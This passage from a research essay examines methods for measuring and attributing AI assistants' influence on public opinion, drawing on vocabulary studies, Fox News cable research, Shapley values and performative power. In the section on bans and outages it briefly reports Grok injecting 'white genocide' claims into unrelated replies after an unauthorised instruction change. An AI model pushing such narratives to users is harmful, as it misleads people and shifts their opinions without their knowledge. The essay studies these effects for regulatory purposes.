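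A rise in such words in published writing would be weak evidence that people's own language had changed, because the model may have written the text. Yakura and colleagues therefore studied speech. They collected podcasts from 2017 to April 2026, used software to pick out unscripted conversation, and kept 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours). They transcribed every episode with the same speech-recognition model so that a change in transcription software could not be mistaken for a change in speech.

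For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control from other words. They considered only words that GPT neither overuses nor avoids. They also excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the favoured word, because if people say "delve" instead of "explore", ChatGPT has made "explore" rarer and it is no longer a fair comparison. From the remaining words, they took the 100 whose use had been most similar to the favoured word's over the six years before the release, and found the mix that matched it best.

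The table shows how the share of episodes containing "delve" compared with this baseline.

| Podcast category | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample from all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

The 44% rise has a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The education figure falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and "delve" was slightly less common in sports podcasts than the baseline predicted.

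Yakura and colleagues ran two kinds of placebo test to check that their method does not produce false positives. In the first, they treated each of the 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT favoured it and built a synthetic control for it. None departed from its baseline after the release as sharply as "delve" did, relative to how well the baseline had fitted before. In the second, they moved ChatGPT's release date to each of 28 earlier months. For the 36 words that GPT favours most, the average change in growth at these false dates was close to zero. At the real date, growth increased by the equivalent of about 8% a year.

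Of those 36 words, 28 became more common relative to their baselines, 13 of them clearly, while only two became clearly less common. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not show a corresponding decline.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "cup" or "mug", chosen at random for each participant. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

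The experiment makes the podcast result more believable, although it followed people for minutes and the podcasts cover years. It also can't show how much of the rise on podcasts came from people who used ChatGPT and how much from people who picked up the words from others, but setting a limit on the total effect would not require separating the two.

The later fall is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce such a limit. A regulator would have measured a large increase in early 2024 but a decrease in 2026. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's models also changed, and GPT-5 uses the word less than human writers do. If people can react against an assistant's vocabulary, they might react against its opinions too. That would violate the assumption that an assistant moves everyone in the same direction, which narrowed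 the bounds in the section on theory.

### Why opinions are harder to measure than words

Yakura and colleagues credit their result partly to "a rare window of measurement". For about 18 months, millions of people used one dominant model, GPT-3.5, which had an unusually distinctive vocabulary. Removing ChatGPT would have removed most of the AI that people talked to, so the no-AI baseline and the removal baseline were almost the same. Usage has since spread across many companies' models, which Yakura and colleagues say makes attribution increasingly complex.

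The study also measured word choice rather than what speakers believed, and someone can start saying "delve" without changing their mind about anything. Its method depends on features of vocabulary that opinions mostly lack. The researchers could choose from thousands of words, each with a monthly record going back years. The use of common words also changes slowly, and nobody runs campaigns to promote or discourage words like "meticulous".

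A similar design for opinions would compare issues instead of words. An auditor would measure how far the assistant leans to one side on each issue in a long-running survey, then use the issues where it does not lean to build a baseline for those where it does. If opinion moved most on the issues with the strongest lean, and began to move only after the release, this would be good evidence of an effect.

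But most surveys repeat dozens of questions rather than thousands, and usually once a year or less. News also affects particular issues, so a mass shooting could move opinion on gun control while leaving the comparison issues unchanged. Opinions also influence one another. If an assistant persuades people to support a carbon tax, they may become more favourable to wind farms as well, even if the assistant never took a side on wind farms. Using wind farms as a comparison issue would then underestimate the assistant's effect. Yakura and colleagues face a milder version of this problem. They accept that ChatGPT may have affected their comparison words, in which case their estimate is the difference between its effects on favoured words and on comparison words.

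### New model versions and the range of ideas

A researcher can look for changes when one version of ChatGPT replaces another, instead of comparing a world with ChatGPT to one without it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) did this with chat logs in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They suspected a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and learn from the users they have influenced. If so, each new version would narrow the range of ideas in circulation.

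Their data came from a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models and recorded 837,989 conversations by 167,062 people over about a year. They used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged these in a hierarchy from general to specific. For their main analysis, they kept only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

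They then calculated the diversity of a collection of concepts $\mathcal C$ as

$$D(\mathcal C)=1-\frac{\log \mathbb E_{u,v}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log|T|}.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are two concepts drawn at random from $\mathcal C$, $|T|$ is the size of the whole tree, and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest branch that contains both. The score is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

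Qiu and colleagues looked for bends in the trend of this score on the days when the website switched to a new version. This method, called a regression kink design, relies on most other influences changing smoothly. If they do, a sudden bend on the day of the switch suggests that the new version caused it. The researchers acknowledge that people may move to other companies' assistants, but argue that those companies' releases did not coincide with the switches.

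On Qiu and colleagues' main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three switches they could study. Other results were less consistent. For one version of GPT-3.5, the size and even the direction of the bend depended on how they measured diversity. Over the whole period, the diversity of users' moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for who those users were, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as "partially supporting the hypothesis" and say they are not certain why the drops occur.

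That caution is justified. The study measured the ideas in people's messages to a chatbot, and a message is often a request for help with a task. Someone who asks for an essay against the death penalty may be a student whose teacher chose the topic. A new version of the chatbot can also change what people use it for without changing what they believe. The assumption of smooth change is doubtful for politics too, since the outbreak of a war can change what people write about overnight.

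The logs include only people who used the models, which is a larger limitation for a baseline. Even a convincing change in trend at a release would show only how one version differed from the last among users of one website. Both versions might have moved opinion far from where it would have been without them.

### Fox News and the cable companies

The best precedent for attributing political change to a single medium comes from American television. Fox News, a conservative news channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. Local cable companies decided whether to carry it. Most had limited channel capacity, and they reached agreements with Fox at different times, so some towns had the channel by the 2000 presidential election while others nearby did not.

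*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared how the Republican share of the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns, 20% of which had Fox News by the 2000 election. The Republican share rose by 5.9 percentage points in towns with the channel and by 7.1 points in towns without it, so the raw comparison wrongly suggested that Fox News had lowered the Republican share by 1.2 points.

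But the two groups of towns differed in other ways. Fox News spread first through large cable systems, which tended to serve bigger and more urban places. When DellaVigna and Kaplan gave more weight to towns with more voters, and compared towns in the same area with similar populations and cable systems, they found that Fox News added 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to the Republican share.

Two checks make the second result more believable than the first. Among towns in the same area with similar cable systems, a town's vote in 1996 did not predict whether it would have Fox News by 2000. The towns that later got the channel had also not been moving towards the Republicans relative to the others between 1988 and 1996.

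Even this study had a contaminated comparison group. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, obtained better records and found that nearly 40% of the towns counted as having no access to Fox News in 2000 actually had it. They updated the range to 0.26 to 0.36 points. Establishing who has encountered text that an assistant wrote or edited will be harder than establishing which towns had a television channel.

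Within a few years almost every cable subscriber could watch Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Assistants are in much the same position today. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used differences in the channel's number across cable systems. People watch a channel more at number 25 than at number 65, and Fox News's number depended largely on when a cable system had upgraded its equipment and which slots were free.

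This works only if cable companies did not give Fox News a better position where viewers already liked it. Martin and Yurukoglu tested this with satellite television subscribers in the same areas. These subscribers see one national list of channels, so the local cable position cannot affect how much Fox News they watch. They did not watch more Fox News in places where its cable position was better, as they would have if cable companies had been responding to local tastes.

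The researchers could then use channel position as what statisticians call an instrument, something that changes people's exposure but has no other route to the outcome. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$\text{effect of a minute's viewing}=\frac{\text{difference in vote share}}{\text{difference in minutes watched}} .$$

A typical improvement in channel position led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week. The extra viewing raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among people who watched more because of the channel's position.

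A regulator would want to know the effect of the whole channel, which requires much more extrapolation. Yurukoglu explained in an interview with the American Economic Association that researchers use channel positions to measure the effect of viewing, then scale it up to the amount people actually watch. Martin and Yurukoglu did this with a model of which channels people watch and how viewing changes their politics. They estimated that removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because more people watched and because the channel became more conservative.

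These are removal baselines, since the other news channels remain. They are also much less certain than the effect of a few extra minutes. There are no data on how a country with cable news but without Fox News would have voted in 2008, so that part of the answer has to come from the model.

Other researchers have since studied opinions as well as votes. *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) reports that Fox News moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right between 2000 and 2020. *The Effect of Fox News on Health Behavior during COVID-19* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) used channel position to study the effect of the network's early scepticism about the virus. Where channel position had raised viewing, people were less likely to stay at home and bought fewer masks and cleaning products.

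Comparisons between places miss any effect the places share. If Fox News changed what Republican candidates said or what national newspapers covered, it also influenced people in towns that did not have it. For a medium with national reach, this shared effect could be larger than the effect the studies measured.

### Looking for a channel position for assistants

Fox News spread unevenly because it depended on local cable companies, whereas a web-based assistant can reach every town in a country on the same day. People then adopt the assistant at different rates, but those differences are a poor substitute for uneven availability. Places where many people use assistants are likely to be younger and more educated, and opinion there may have been changing anyway. Such differences between places can even give an estimated effect the wrong sign, as happened in the raw comparison of towns with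 and without Fox News.

Default settings are a better candidate for an instrument. Some people use a particular assistant because it came with their phone or because their employer pays for it. Suppose one brand of phone comes with the assistant and another does not, and this raises the share of owners who discuss politics with it by 5 percentage points. If support for a policy is 0.1 points higher among owners of the first brand, the instrument formula gives an average effect of $0.1/0.05=2$ points among people who discuss politics with the assistant because it came with their phone.

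People who buy different phones may differ in income and politics, so the researcher would have to show that the two groups' opinions had moved together before the assistant appeared. She would also need to survey about 3.9 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points.

Studies of Fox News could detect small effects because official election results include every vote in every town. A researcher studying an assistant could use election results only if the default assistant varied between places, for instance because one phone company dominates some regions, or if the rollout were randomised by region. Comparing places would also capture some spillover, which comparing individual phone owners mostly misses.

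### Bans, outages and changes of instructions

In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. A sudden block like this seems to offer the comparison missing elsewhere, because one country loses access while its neighbours keep it.

But opinion probably responds too slowly for four weeks to be enough. In the first of the two invented countries in the section on theory, people adjust each month to last month's average opinion. With half the population using the assistant, average opinion is 44, and without the assistant it would eventually return to 40. After a one-month ban, it would fall only to 43, a quarter of the way. Even this fall assumes that users lose the direct effect immediately, but in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than a third of the effect remained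 a month after a single conversation.

A change of one point would also be too small for ordinary polls to detect. Comparing Italy with another country before and during a ban takes four polls. If each has 1,000 respondents, the smallest change that researchers could detect 80% of the time is about nine points. Detecting a one-point change equally reliably would take about 78,000 respondents per poll, or somewhat fewer if the pollsters interviewed the same people twice. Outages of a few hours are even less useful for studying opinion, though they may show how much people rely on an assistant for work.

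A ban can also remove more than the assistant. When Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X in the late summer of 2024, Brazilians lost Grok and the rest of the platform, and the suspension overlapped with campaigns for municipal elections. If opinion changed in those weeks, researchers could not tell whether the missing assistant, the missing posts or the campaign caused it. A ban provides a removal baseline at best, and some users get around the block.

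A sudden change in a model's behaviour is closer to the neutral-version baseline, because people keep using the same product while its lean changes. In May 2025, for example, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. But the episode quickly became news, and many people who had never used Grok read about the claims and the controversy. Any change in opinion could therefore have come from the coverage.

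Changes to an assistant that nobody reports are more useful than publicized ones. If xAI quietly dropped Grok's guideline about challenging mainstream narratives and changed nothing else that day, a researcher already surveying a large group of Grok users every week could look for a change in their opinions. She would also need a dated record of changes to the model and a comparison group of people who do not use Grok but follow the same news.

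### Slow adoption and other events

The examples so far depend on sharp changes, but most of an assistant's influence probably builds up slowly. Adoption takes months or years, and persuasion may take longer still, so a short study around the launch will miss most of the effect. A longer study will include more of the other causes of opinion change. For example, ChatGPT appeared about five weeks after Elon Musk took control of Twitter, so a study of online political opinion that started in late 2022 would include both changes from the start.

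Some simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to wait for a clear answer. Suppose an assistant moves support for a policy by 0.1 points a month, while other causes move it up or down at random by about 0.5 points a month. After $m$ months, the assistant's effect is $0.1m$ and the typical size of the random drift is $0.5\sqrt m$. The effect stands out reliably when it is about 2.8 times the drift:

$$\frac{0.1\,m}{0.5\sqrt m}\ge 2.8 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\ge 196 .$$

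That is more than 16 years, even with perfect polls. A good synthetic control shortens the wait by removing changes the country shares with others. If it halved the unexplained drift, 49 months would be enough. But by then the assistant would have moved opinion by almost five points, which might be well over the limit, and the developer would have replaced the model many times.

### No country without assistants

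A synthetic control for a country requires other countries that assistants have not affected, and there are few of these. Where a company does not offer its assistant, people can often reach it through another country's network or use a rival, and they read foreign posts and articles that assistants helped to write. Countries isolated from these influences tend to have tightly controlled media or very little internet access, so their opinion trends before 2022 are unlikely to resemble those of a country where assistants are common.

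A partly exposed comparison country can still be useful if the researcher can judge how exposed it is. Suppose assistants affect opinion in the comparison country by a fraction $k$ of their effect in the country under study. Difference-in-differences then measures only the remaining part, so

$$\text{true effect}=\frac{\text{measured difference}}{1-k}.$$

| Exposure of the comparison country ($k$) | True effect if the measured difference is 2 points |
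|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 4 points |
| 0.8 | 10 points |

As assistants spread, $k$ approaches 1, the measured difference shrinks towards zero, and small errors in $k$ produce large errors in the estimate. With a limit of five points, the assistants in this example would be within the limit if $k$ were 0.5 and far over it if $k$ were 0.8. Surveys of how often people use assistants would help estimate $k$, but would miss exposure through other people's writing and conversation.

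Researchers will therefore have to rely increasingly on opinion data from before late 2022, and on forecasts of how that opinion would have developed without assistants. They can improve those forecasts by accounting for measurable events, such as recessions and changes of government, and by testing them on years before assistants existed. But a forecast that is accurate over two years may be inaccurate over ten, and the period these forecasts must cover grows every year.

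## Separating one assistant from other models and the media

A forecast based on opinion data from before late 2022 approximates the no-AI baseline. Even a perfect forecast would give only the combined effect of all assistants, which does not determine how much any one of them contributed. In the example where support for a policy rose from 50% to 58%, assistants together added five points, but removing one of them lowered support by only one point. Suppose the country has just two assistants, A and B. Support would be 53% with neither and 57% with either one alone, and it is 58% with both.

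If support is 58% and would be 53% without AI, the total effect of AI is five points. Assistant A might add all five points while assistant B adds nothing, or each might add 2.5 points whether or not the other exists. A no-AI baseline cannot distinguish these cases, so a researcher also needs to know where A's users would go if A disappeared and what answers they would get there.

### Where users would go

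The example's numbers could arise as follows. A and B each serve half of all users, and each half accounts for 2.5 of the five points. If A disappears, 60% of its users move to B, which influences them just as much, and the other 40% stop using assistants. The total opinion change then shrinks by 40% of 2.5 points, which is one point. If all of A's users moved to B, the total would stay the same. The effect of removing A therefore depends on substitution as well as on A's answers.

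The best measurements of substitution cover the opposite move, from search engines to assistants. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied the desktop browsing of 2,041 households that started using chatbots between December 2022 and December 2023. They compared households that had already adopted a chatbot with those that had not yet. Searches fell slowly after adoption and were more than 20% below their earlier level from about 20 weeks onwards. People searched less for information but just as often for brand names, which they mostly use to reach a company's website. Visits to news sites, Wikipedia and Reddit did not change.

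These households replaced some of their searches with a chatbot, but not their news reading. That may no longer hold, because most chatbots in 2023 could not look up current events. The records also do not show what people asked the chatbots, so the searches they replaced may have had little to do with politics. People who lose an assistant today can also switch to another one they already know, which few could do in 2023.

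In February 2026, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). The shares for seven chatbots add up to 116%, and only about half of adults use chatbots at all (Pew Research Center, 2026), so chatbot users use more than two on average. A smaller survey of 170 mostly tech-savvy users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), found an average of 2.83.

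Trying an assistant is different from relying on it. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American assistant users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task. If ChatGPT closed, someone who had only tried Gemini could easily move there, but the closure might change very little for someone who already asks both about politics. Zou works for Profound, a company in the AI business, but the finding agrees with Pew's figures.

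Some text also passes through several models before anyone else reads it. A participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several assistants, had Claude polish an essay from ChatGPT. Another pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini to find supporting evidence, then returned to ChatGPT to judge the result. If text produced this way changes a reader's mind, each company's usage records would cover only part of how the text was written.

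### How similar the answers are

If an assistant's users switched to another model, the assistant's effect on their opinions would persist only if the new model gave similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared how more than 70 language models answered open-ended questions. It measured similarity using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For its main set of 25 models, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%.

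Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, their threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Nobody had measured how similar human answers to the same questions would be.

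In one test, 15 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics tested.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) avoids part of the problem by comparing different models' answers with repeated answers from one model, always to the same prompt. Across 18 models and 279 prompts, the average distance was 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs. On a scale where 0 means that two models differ as much as random pairs and 1 means that they differ no more than one model differs from itself, this gives

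$$\frac{0.895-0.176}{0.895-0.101}\approx 0.905 .$$

The score is high partly because random pairs are so far apart. Another model's answer is still about 74% further away than a second answer from the same model.

None of these figures measures political lean, since two essays on rent control can share most of their words and reach opposite conclusions. The shared editing biases that Tsirtsis and colleagues found are more relevant because they concern the direction of the change. Such agreement is likely to continue because the models are trained in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that they learn to predict the next word from overlapping collections of web text and then go through similar fine-tuning, the extra training that shapes a model's answers.

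### Dividing the five points

If A and B lean alike, there are at least three defensible ways to say how much A contributed.

| Rule | A | B | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 2 | What would change if A closed and B stayed open? |
| Effect alone | 4 | 4 | 8 | What would A do in a country without B? |
| Equal credit | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | What is a fair share of the total? |

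Of the three measures, only equal credit adds up to the five points that the assistants caused together. The removal effects add up to two points, and the effects of each assistant alone add up to eight.

The equal-credit split is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It imagines the assistants arriving one at a time and credits each with the change on its arrival, averaged over every possible order. If A arrives first it adds four points, and if it arrives second it adds one, so its average is 2.5. For a set $N$ of $n$ assistants, where $v(S)$ is the number of points that the assistants in $S$ would add if only they existed, assistant $i$ gets

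$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

This rule needs far more information than the other two. With seven assistants, as in Pew's list, the formula requires average opinion in 128 worlds, one for each possible set of assistants, and only one of those worlds exists.

The answer also depends on how the regulator counts assistants. Suppose B's developer sells the same model under two brand names. Any one of the three products alone would add four points, and any two or all three together would add five. A now gets $(4+1+0)/3\approx1.7$ points, down from 2.5, although the second brand changed nobody's opinion. If the limit is two points, A and B both exceeded it before, but all three products now comply. Counting underlying models instead of brands would close this loophole, but a company could still get around the limit by training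 two slightly different models.

Dividing the total among assistants by market share is simpler and needs only one baseline. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) reports from Sensor Tower data that ChatGPT had 46.4% of global users at the end of May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. In a country with the same shares, this method would attribute about 2.3 of the five points to ChatGPT, 1.4 to Gemini and 0.5 to Claude. But it would hold a company responsible for its rivals' lean even if its own assistant never leaned. A regulator could reduce this unfairness by weighting each share by the measured lean of the assistant's answers.

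### When either assistant would have been enough

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This test applies the removal rule to a single event, and it fails when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. In the standard illustration, two people light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so under the test, neither person caused the harm.

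The same problem could arise with two assistants, A and B. Suppose the policy in the example goes to a referendum, needs 55% to pass, and gets 58%. It would still have passed with 57% if only A or only B had been absent, but without both it would have failed with 53%. Under the but-for test, neither assistant caused the result, although the two together did.

Some legal scholars use a different test for such cases, in which a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it. The news and A's influence were together enough to pass the referendum, and the news alone was not, so A's influence was a cause. The same is true of B's. This test fits most people's judgement about the fires, but it determines only whether a factor was a cause, and a rule with a limit in points also requires the size of the effect.

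A regulator can avoid much of the difficulty by first limiting the assistants' combined effect, then dividing responsibility for any excess. If the joint limit is four points, the two assistants' combined effect of five points exceeds it by one, and equal credit would make each developer responsible for half a point. This still requires a no-AI baseline, and it makes each developer's obligations depend partly on its competitors' behaviour. A developer might reasonably call that unfair, though the but-for test would hold neither developer responsible.

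### Performative power

Competition authorities face a similar problem when they want to know how much power one online platform has. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose measuring how far a firm's choices can move the people who interact with it. Number those people from 1 to $m$. Let $y_i$ be some fact about person $i$ now, such as an opinion, and $y_i(f)$ the same fact if the firm took action $f$. With $d$ as the distance between the two, the firm's performative power is

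$$P=\max_{f}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb E\,d\big(y_i,\,y_i(f)\big),$$

where $f$ ranges over the actions open to the firm.

It is the average distance people would move under whichever available action moves them most. An investigator does not have to define the market, count the competitors or know what the firm is trying to achieve.

The definition averages how far each person's opinion moves, so movements in opposite directions do not cancel out. The invented assistant P from the opening section left average opinion at 0.50 but moved its five people's opinions by an average of 0.20. If the developer's available actions include withdrawing P, the developer's performative power over those five people is at least 0.20.

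Performative power depends on which actions are counted, just as an estimated effect depends on the baseline. Suppose the population is everyone in the example's country. If A's developer can only withdraw A, the developer's performative power is at least one point. If it can also switch A to a neutral version, which would lower support from 58% to 55%, its power is at least three points. If it could make A lean much harder, its power might be larger still, even if it never did so. Performative power therefore suits questions about what a company could do, whereas a collective-effect constraint limits what the assistant does. The two are similar when the investigator counts only one action and chooses it to match the baseline.

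### Competitors with no power

Hardt and colleagues prove that two competing firms can both have zero performative power. In their model, each firm accepts people whose score is above a threshold, and people can raise their scores with effort. For example, two video platforms might each recommend videos above a threshold of predicted quality, and creators might rework their videos to qualify. Creators compare the two thresholds and choose the platform that suits them better. Each platform gains from accepting good videos and loses from accepting bad ones, and it will not set a threshold so low that it loses overall.

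If one platform's threshold is higher than it needs to be, the other can attract its creators with a slightly lower one. Competition pushes both down to the lowest threshold that does not lose money. If a platform then raised its threshold, creators would just use the other platform, and the model rules out lowering the threshold further. Neither platform can change what creators do, so each one's power is zero. The result resembles a classic one in economics, where two sellers of identical goods are enough to drive the price down to cost.

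Two interchangeable assistants can have influence together even when neither has any power alone. Creators in the model rework their videos to reach the threshold that both platforms use, and they would not do so if both disappeared. Each platform has no power only because the other uses the same threshold. Similarly, if all of A's users would move to B and hear the same arguments there, removing A would change nothing, although the two assistants together would still have moved national opinion by five points.

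The result also depends on people noticing a change they dislike and leaving. Creators know the thresholds, but few people could tell that an assistant's answers on rent control had started to lean. If A's lean grew and its users stayed, their opinions could change even if an identical rival were available. The result therefore applies much better to withdrawing an assistant than to changing its lean.

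In another model by Hardt and colleagues, people spread themselves evenly over many firms, and each firm's power shrinks as the number of firms grows. If the firms collude, their power adds up to that of a monopoly. Assistants trained on similar data could have the same effect without any agreement between their developers, and competition law might not cover this because it targets collusion.

### An experiment on search results

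Performative power has been successfully tested in practice in one setting, search engines. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) studied how far Google can redirect clicks by rearranging its results. The question came from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

Researchers built a browser extension that intercepted each page of search results and randomly left it alone, swapped two results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice. The researchers needed no help from Google because the extension changed the page on the user's own computer. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

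Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut the share by 27 percentage points. On pages that had a shopping box, a lower position combined with advertisements and boxes above the top result reduced its clicks by 66%.

These figures are lower bounds on performative power, because Google could take other actions with larger effects. They also apply only to clicks on Google. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, shows how to scale them up to a competitor's total search traffic. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and the site is among the top two results for 70% of those visits. The calculation lowers the 66% by a fifth because the effect is smaller in second place. Google can then influence about

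$$0.8\times0.7\times(0.8\times0.66)\approx 30\%$$

of that traffic. A large effect on users does not give a firm much power if it reaches few of the relevant people, and neither does a large audience if the effect is small.

A similar extension for assistants on the web could add a hidden instruction to a user's political questions, such as a request to cover both sides, and researchers could survey the user later. This would approximate a neutral version of the assistant without the developer's cooperation, although the instruction may not remove a lean completely. Volunteers would have to agree to hidden changes in advance.

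Opinions would be much harder to study than clicks, though. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assumed that the arrangement of one page does not affect what a user does on the next, so they could treat each click as a separate trial. But an answer about rent control on Monday may still influence the user's opinion on Friday. Researchers would therefore have to give each user the same version throughout, and 85 volunteers would provide 85 observations instead of tens of thousands. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the smallest effect such a trial could reliably detect is about 15 points. Detecting much smaller effects would require thousands of volunteers, and the trial would still miss spillover.

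### What records alone can identify

Sometimes researchers have only a platform's records and cannot change anything. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, work out when that is enough. They model what a user consumes in week $t$, $x_t$, and what the platform does that week, $u_t$, as

$$x_t=f(x_{t-1})+g(u_{t-1})+\xi_t,\qquad u_t=h(x_t)+r(u_{t-1}).$$

The aim is to learn $g$, the effect of the platform's action on the next week's consumption. The term $\xi_t$ is an outside shock, such as a news event that makes people watch videos about Bitcoin.

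A platform recommends what people already watch. If everyone with the same viewing habits gets the same recommendations, nobody can tell whether the habits or the recommendations caused the next week's viewing. Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two successive weeks solve this, provided the platform responds to them, but that a shock in only one week is not enough in general. With two shocks, two people may watch the same things this week and still get different recommendations because their viewing differed last week. Comparing such people reveals the effect of the recommendations.

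Their proof assumes that the previous week contains everything relevant about the past. Without that assumption, a researcher would have to compare people with matching histories over many weeks, and such matches soon run out. Cheng and colleagues illustrated this with records of avocado prices and sales. When they controlled for one earlier period, every history had a high-price case for comparison. When they controlled for nine, histories making up 25.9% of the data had none. Ignoring anything older than a week may be reasonable for video recommendations, but people can repeat an argument months after hearing it.

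The method also depends on the system adapting to its users, which an assistant may not do. A recommender adjusts to each person's viewing, while an assistant without memory gives much the same answer whatever the user believed last week. An assistant that remembers its users fits the method better.

Rival assistants also make attribution difficult. Cheng and colleagues say researchers may have to measure competitors' performance, because it can influence both the platform and its users. Suppose assistants A and B both start leaning towards a policy in the same week, after the same news. The records then contain no period in which only A leaned. Even a perfect measurement of B's lean would not separate the two assistants' effects on opinion, because any mixture of the two would fit the data.

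### The press as rival, source and carrier

Newspapers and broadcasters compete with assistants for influence, supply them with material, and pass on text that assistants helped write. Each relationship affects attribution differently.

News media compete with the assistant, and they still seem to reach most people directly. The Next Web (2026) reports from Pew's surveys that only 13% of Americans use chatbots for news. If people who lost an assistant turned to a newspaper with the same lean, the removal effect would be small, as it is when they turn to another such assistant. If the newspaper had the opposite lean, removing the assistant could change opinion by more than the assistant's own lean had.

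Attribution changes when the assistant's claims come from the press. Suppose a newspaper prints a misleading claim about a tax, and an assistant that searches the web repeats it to people who never read the paper. Their opinions shift enough to move the national average by two points. This shift required both the newspaper, where the claim originated, and the assistant, which brought it to these people.

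| Rule | Newspaper | Assistant | Sum | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Effect alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal credit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When the assistants were interchangeable, the removal effects added up to too few points. Here they add up to too many, because each link in the chain was necessary. A regulator who added up removal effects could be wrong in either direction. Equal credit still gives the right total, but it counts contributions to the outcome and ignores fault. Splitting the blame evenly may seem unfair if the newspaper invented the claim and the assistant named the paper as its source.

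An assistant can also influence people through the press. A reporter might ask A to summarise a long government report, and A's choice of emphasis might carry over into the article. A would then influence readers who have never used an assistant. Withdrawing A from the whole country would remove this influence, but a trial that withdrew it from a few thousand volunteers would not measure it.

An experimenter could study the two links of this chain separately. She could randomly give half of a newsroom's reporters a neutral version of A and compare the articles the two groups publish. She could then show readers articles from one group or the other and measure their opinions. Multiplying the change in the articles by the readers' response would give a rough estimate for that newspaper. The estimate would miss any change in which stories the paper covers, and reporters who learned of the experiment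 might edit more carefully than usual.

### Data that could separate the paths

The most direct improvement would be to link people's usage logs to repeated surveys of their opinions. Padilla and colleagues could see that a household had visited a chatbot's website, but not what people in the household had asked. Volunteers could share their conversations with every assistant they use, along with their news browsing, and answer the same survey each month. Researchers would then know which assistant someone asked about rent control, and whether they also asked another assistant or read an article about it.

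Such logs would record who encountered what, but people choose their own assistants. In Zou's survey, the average age was 33 for people who mainly used Claude, 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. If support for a policy grew faster among Claude's users than among Gemini's, the difference in age might explain it.

Randomly changing one model solves this problem, and changing two at once can also show how they interact. Suppose an experimenter could give some regions neutral versions of A, B, both or neither, and that support would be 53% where both assistants were neutral.

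| | B leans | B is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| A leans | 58% | 55% |
| A is neutral | 55% | 53% |

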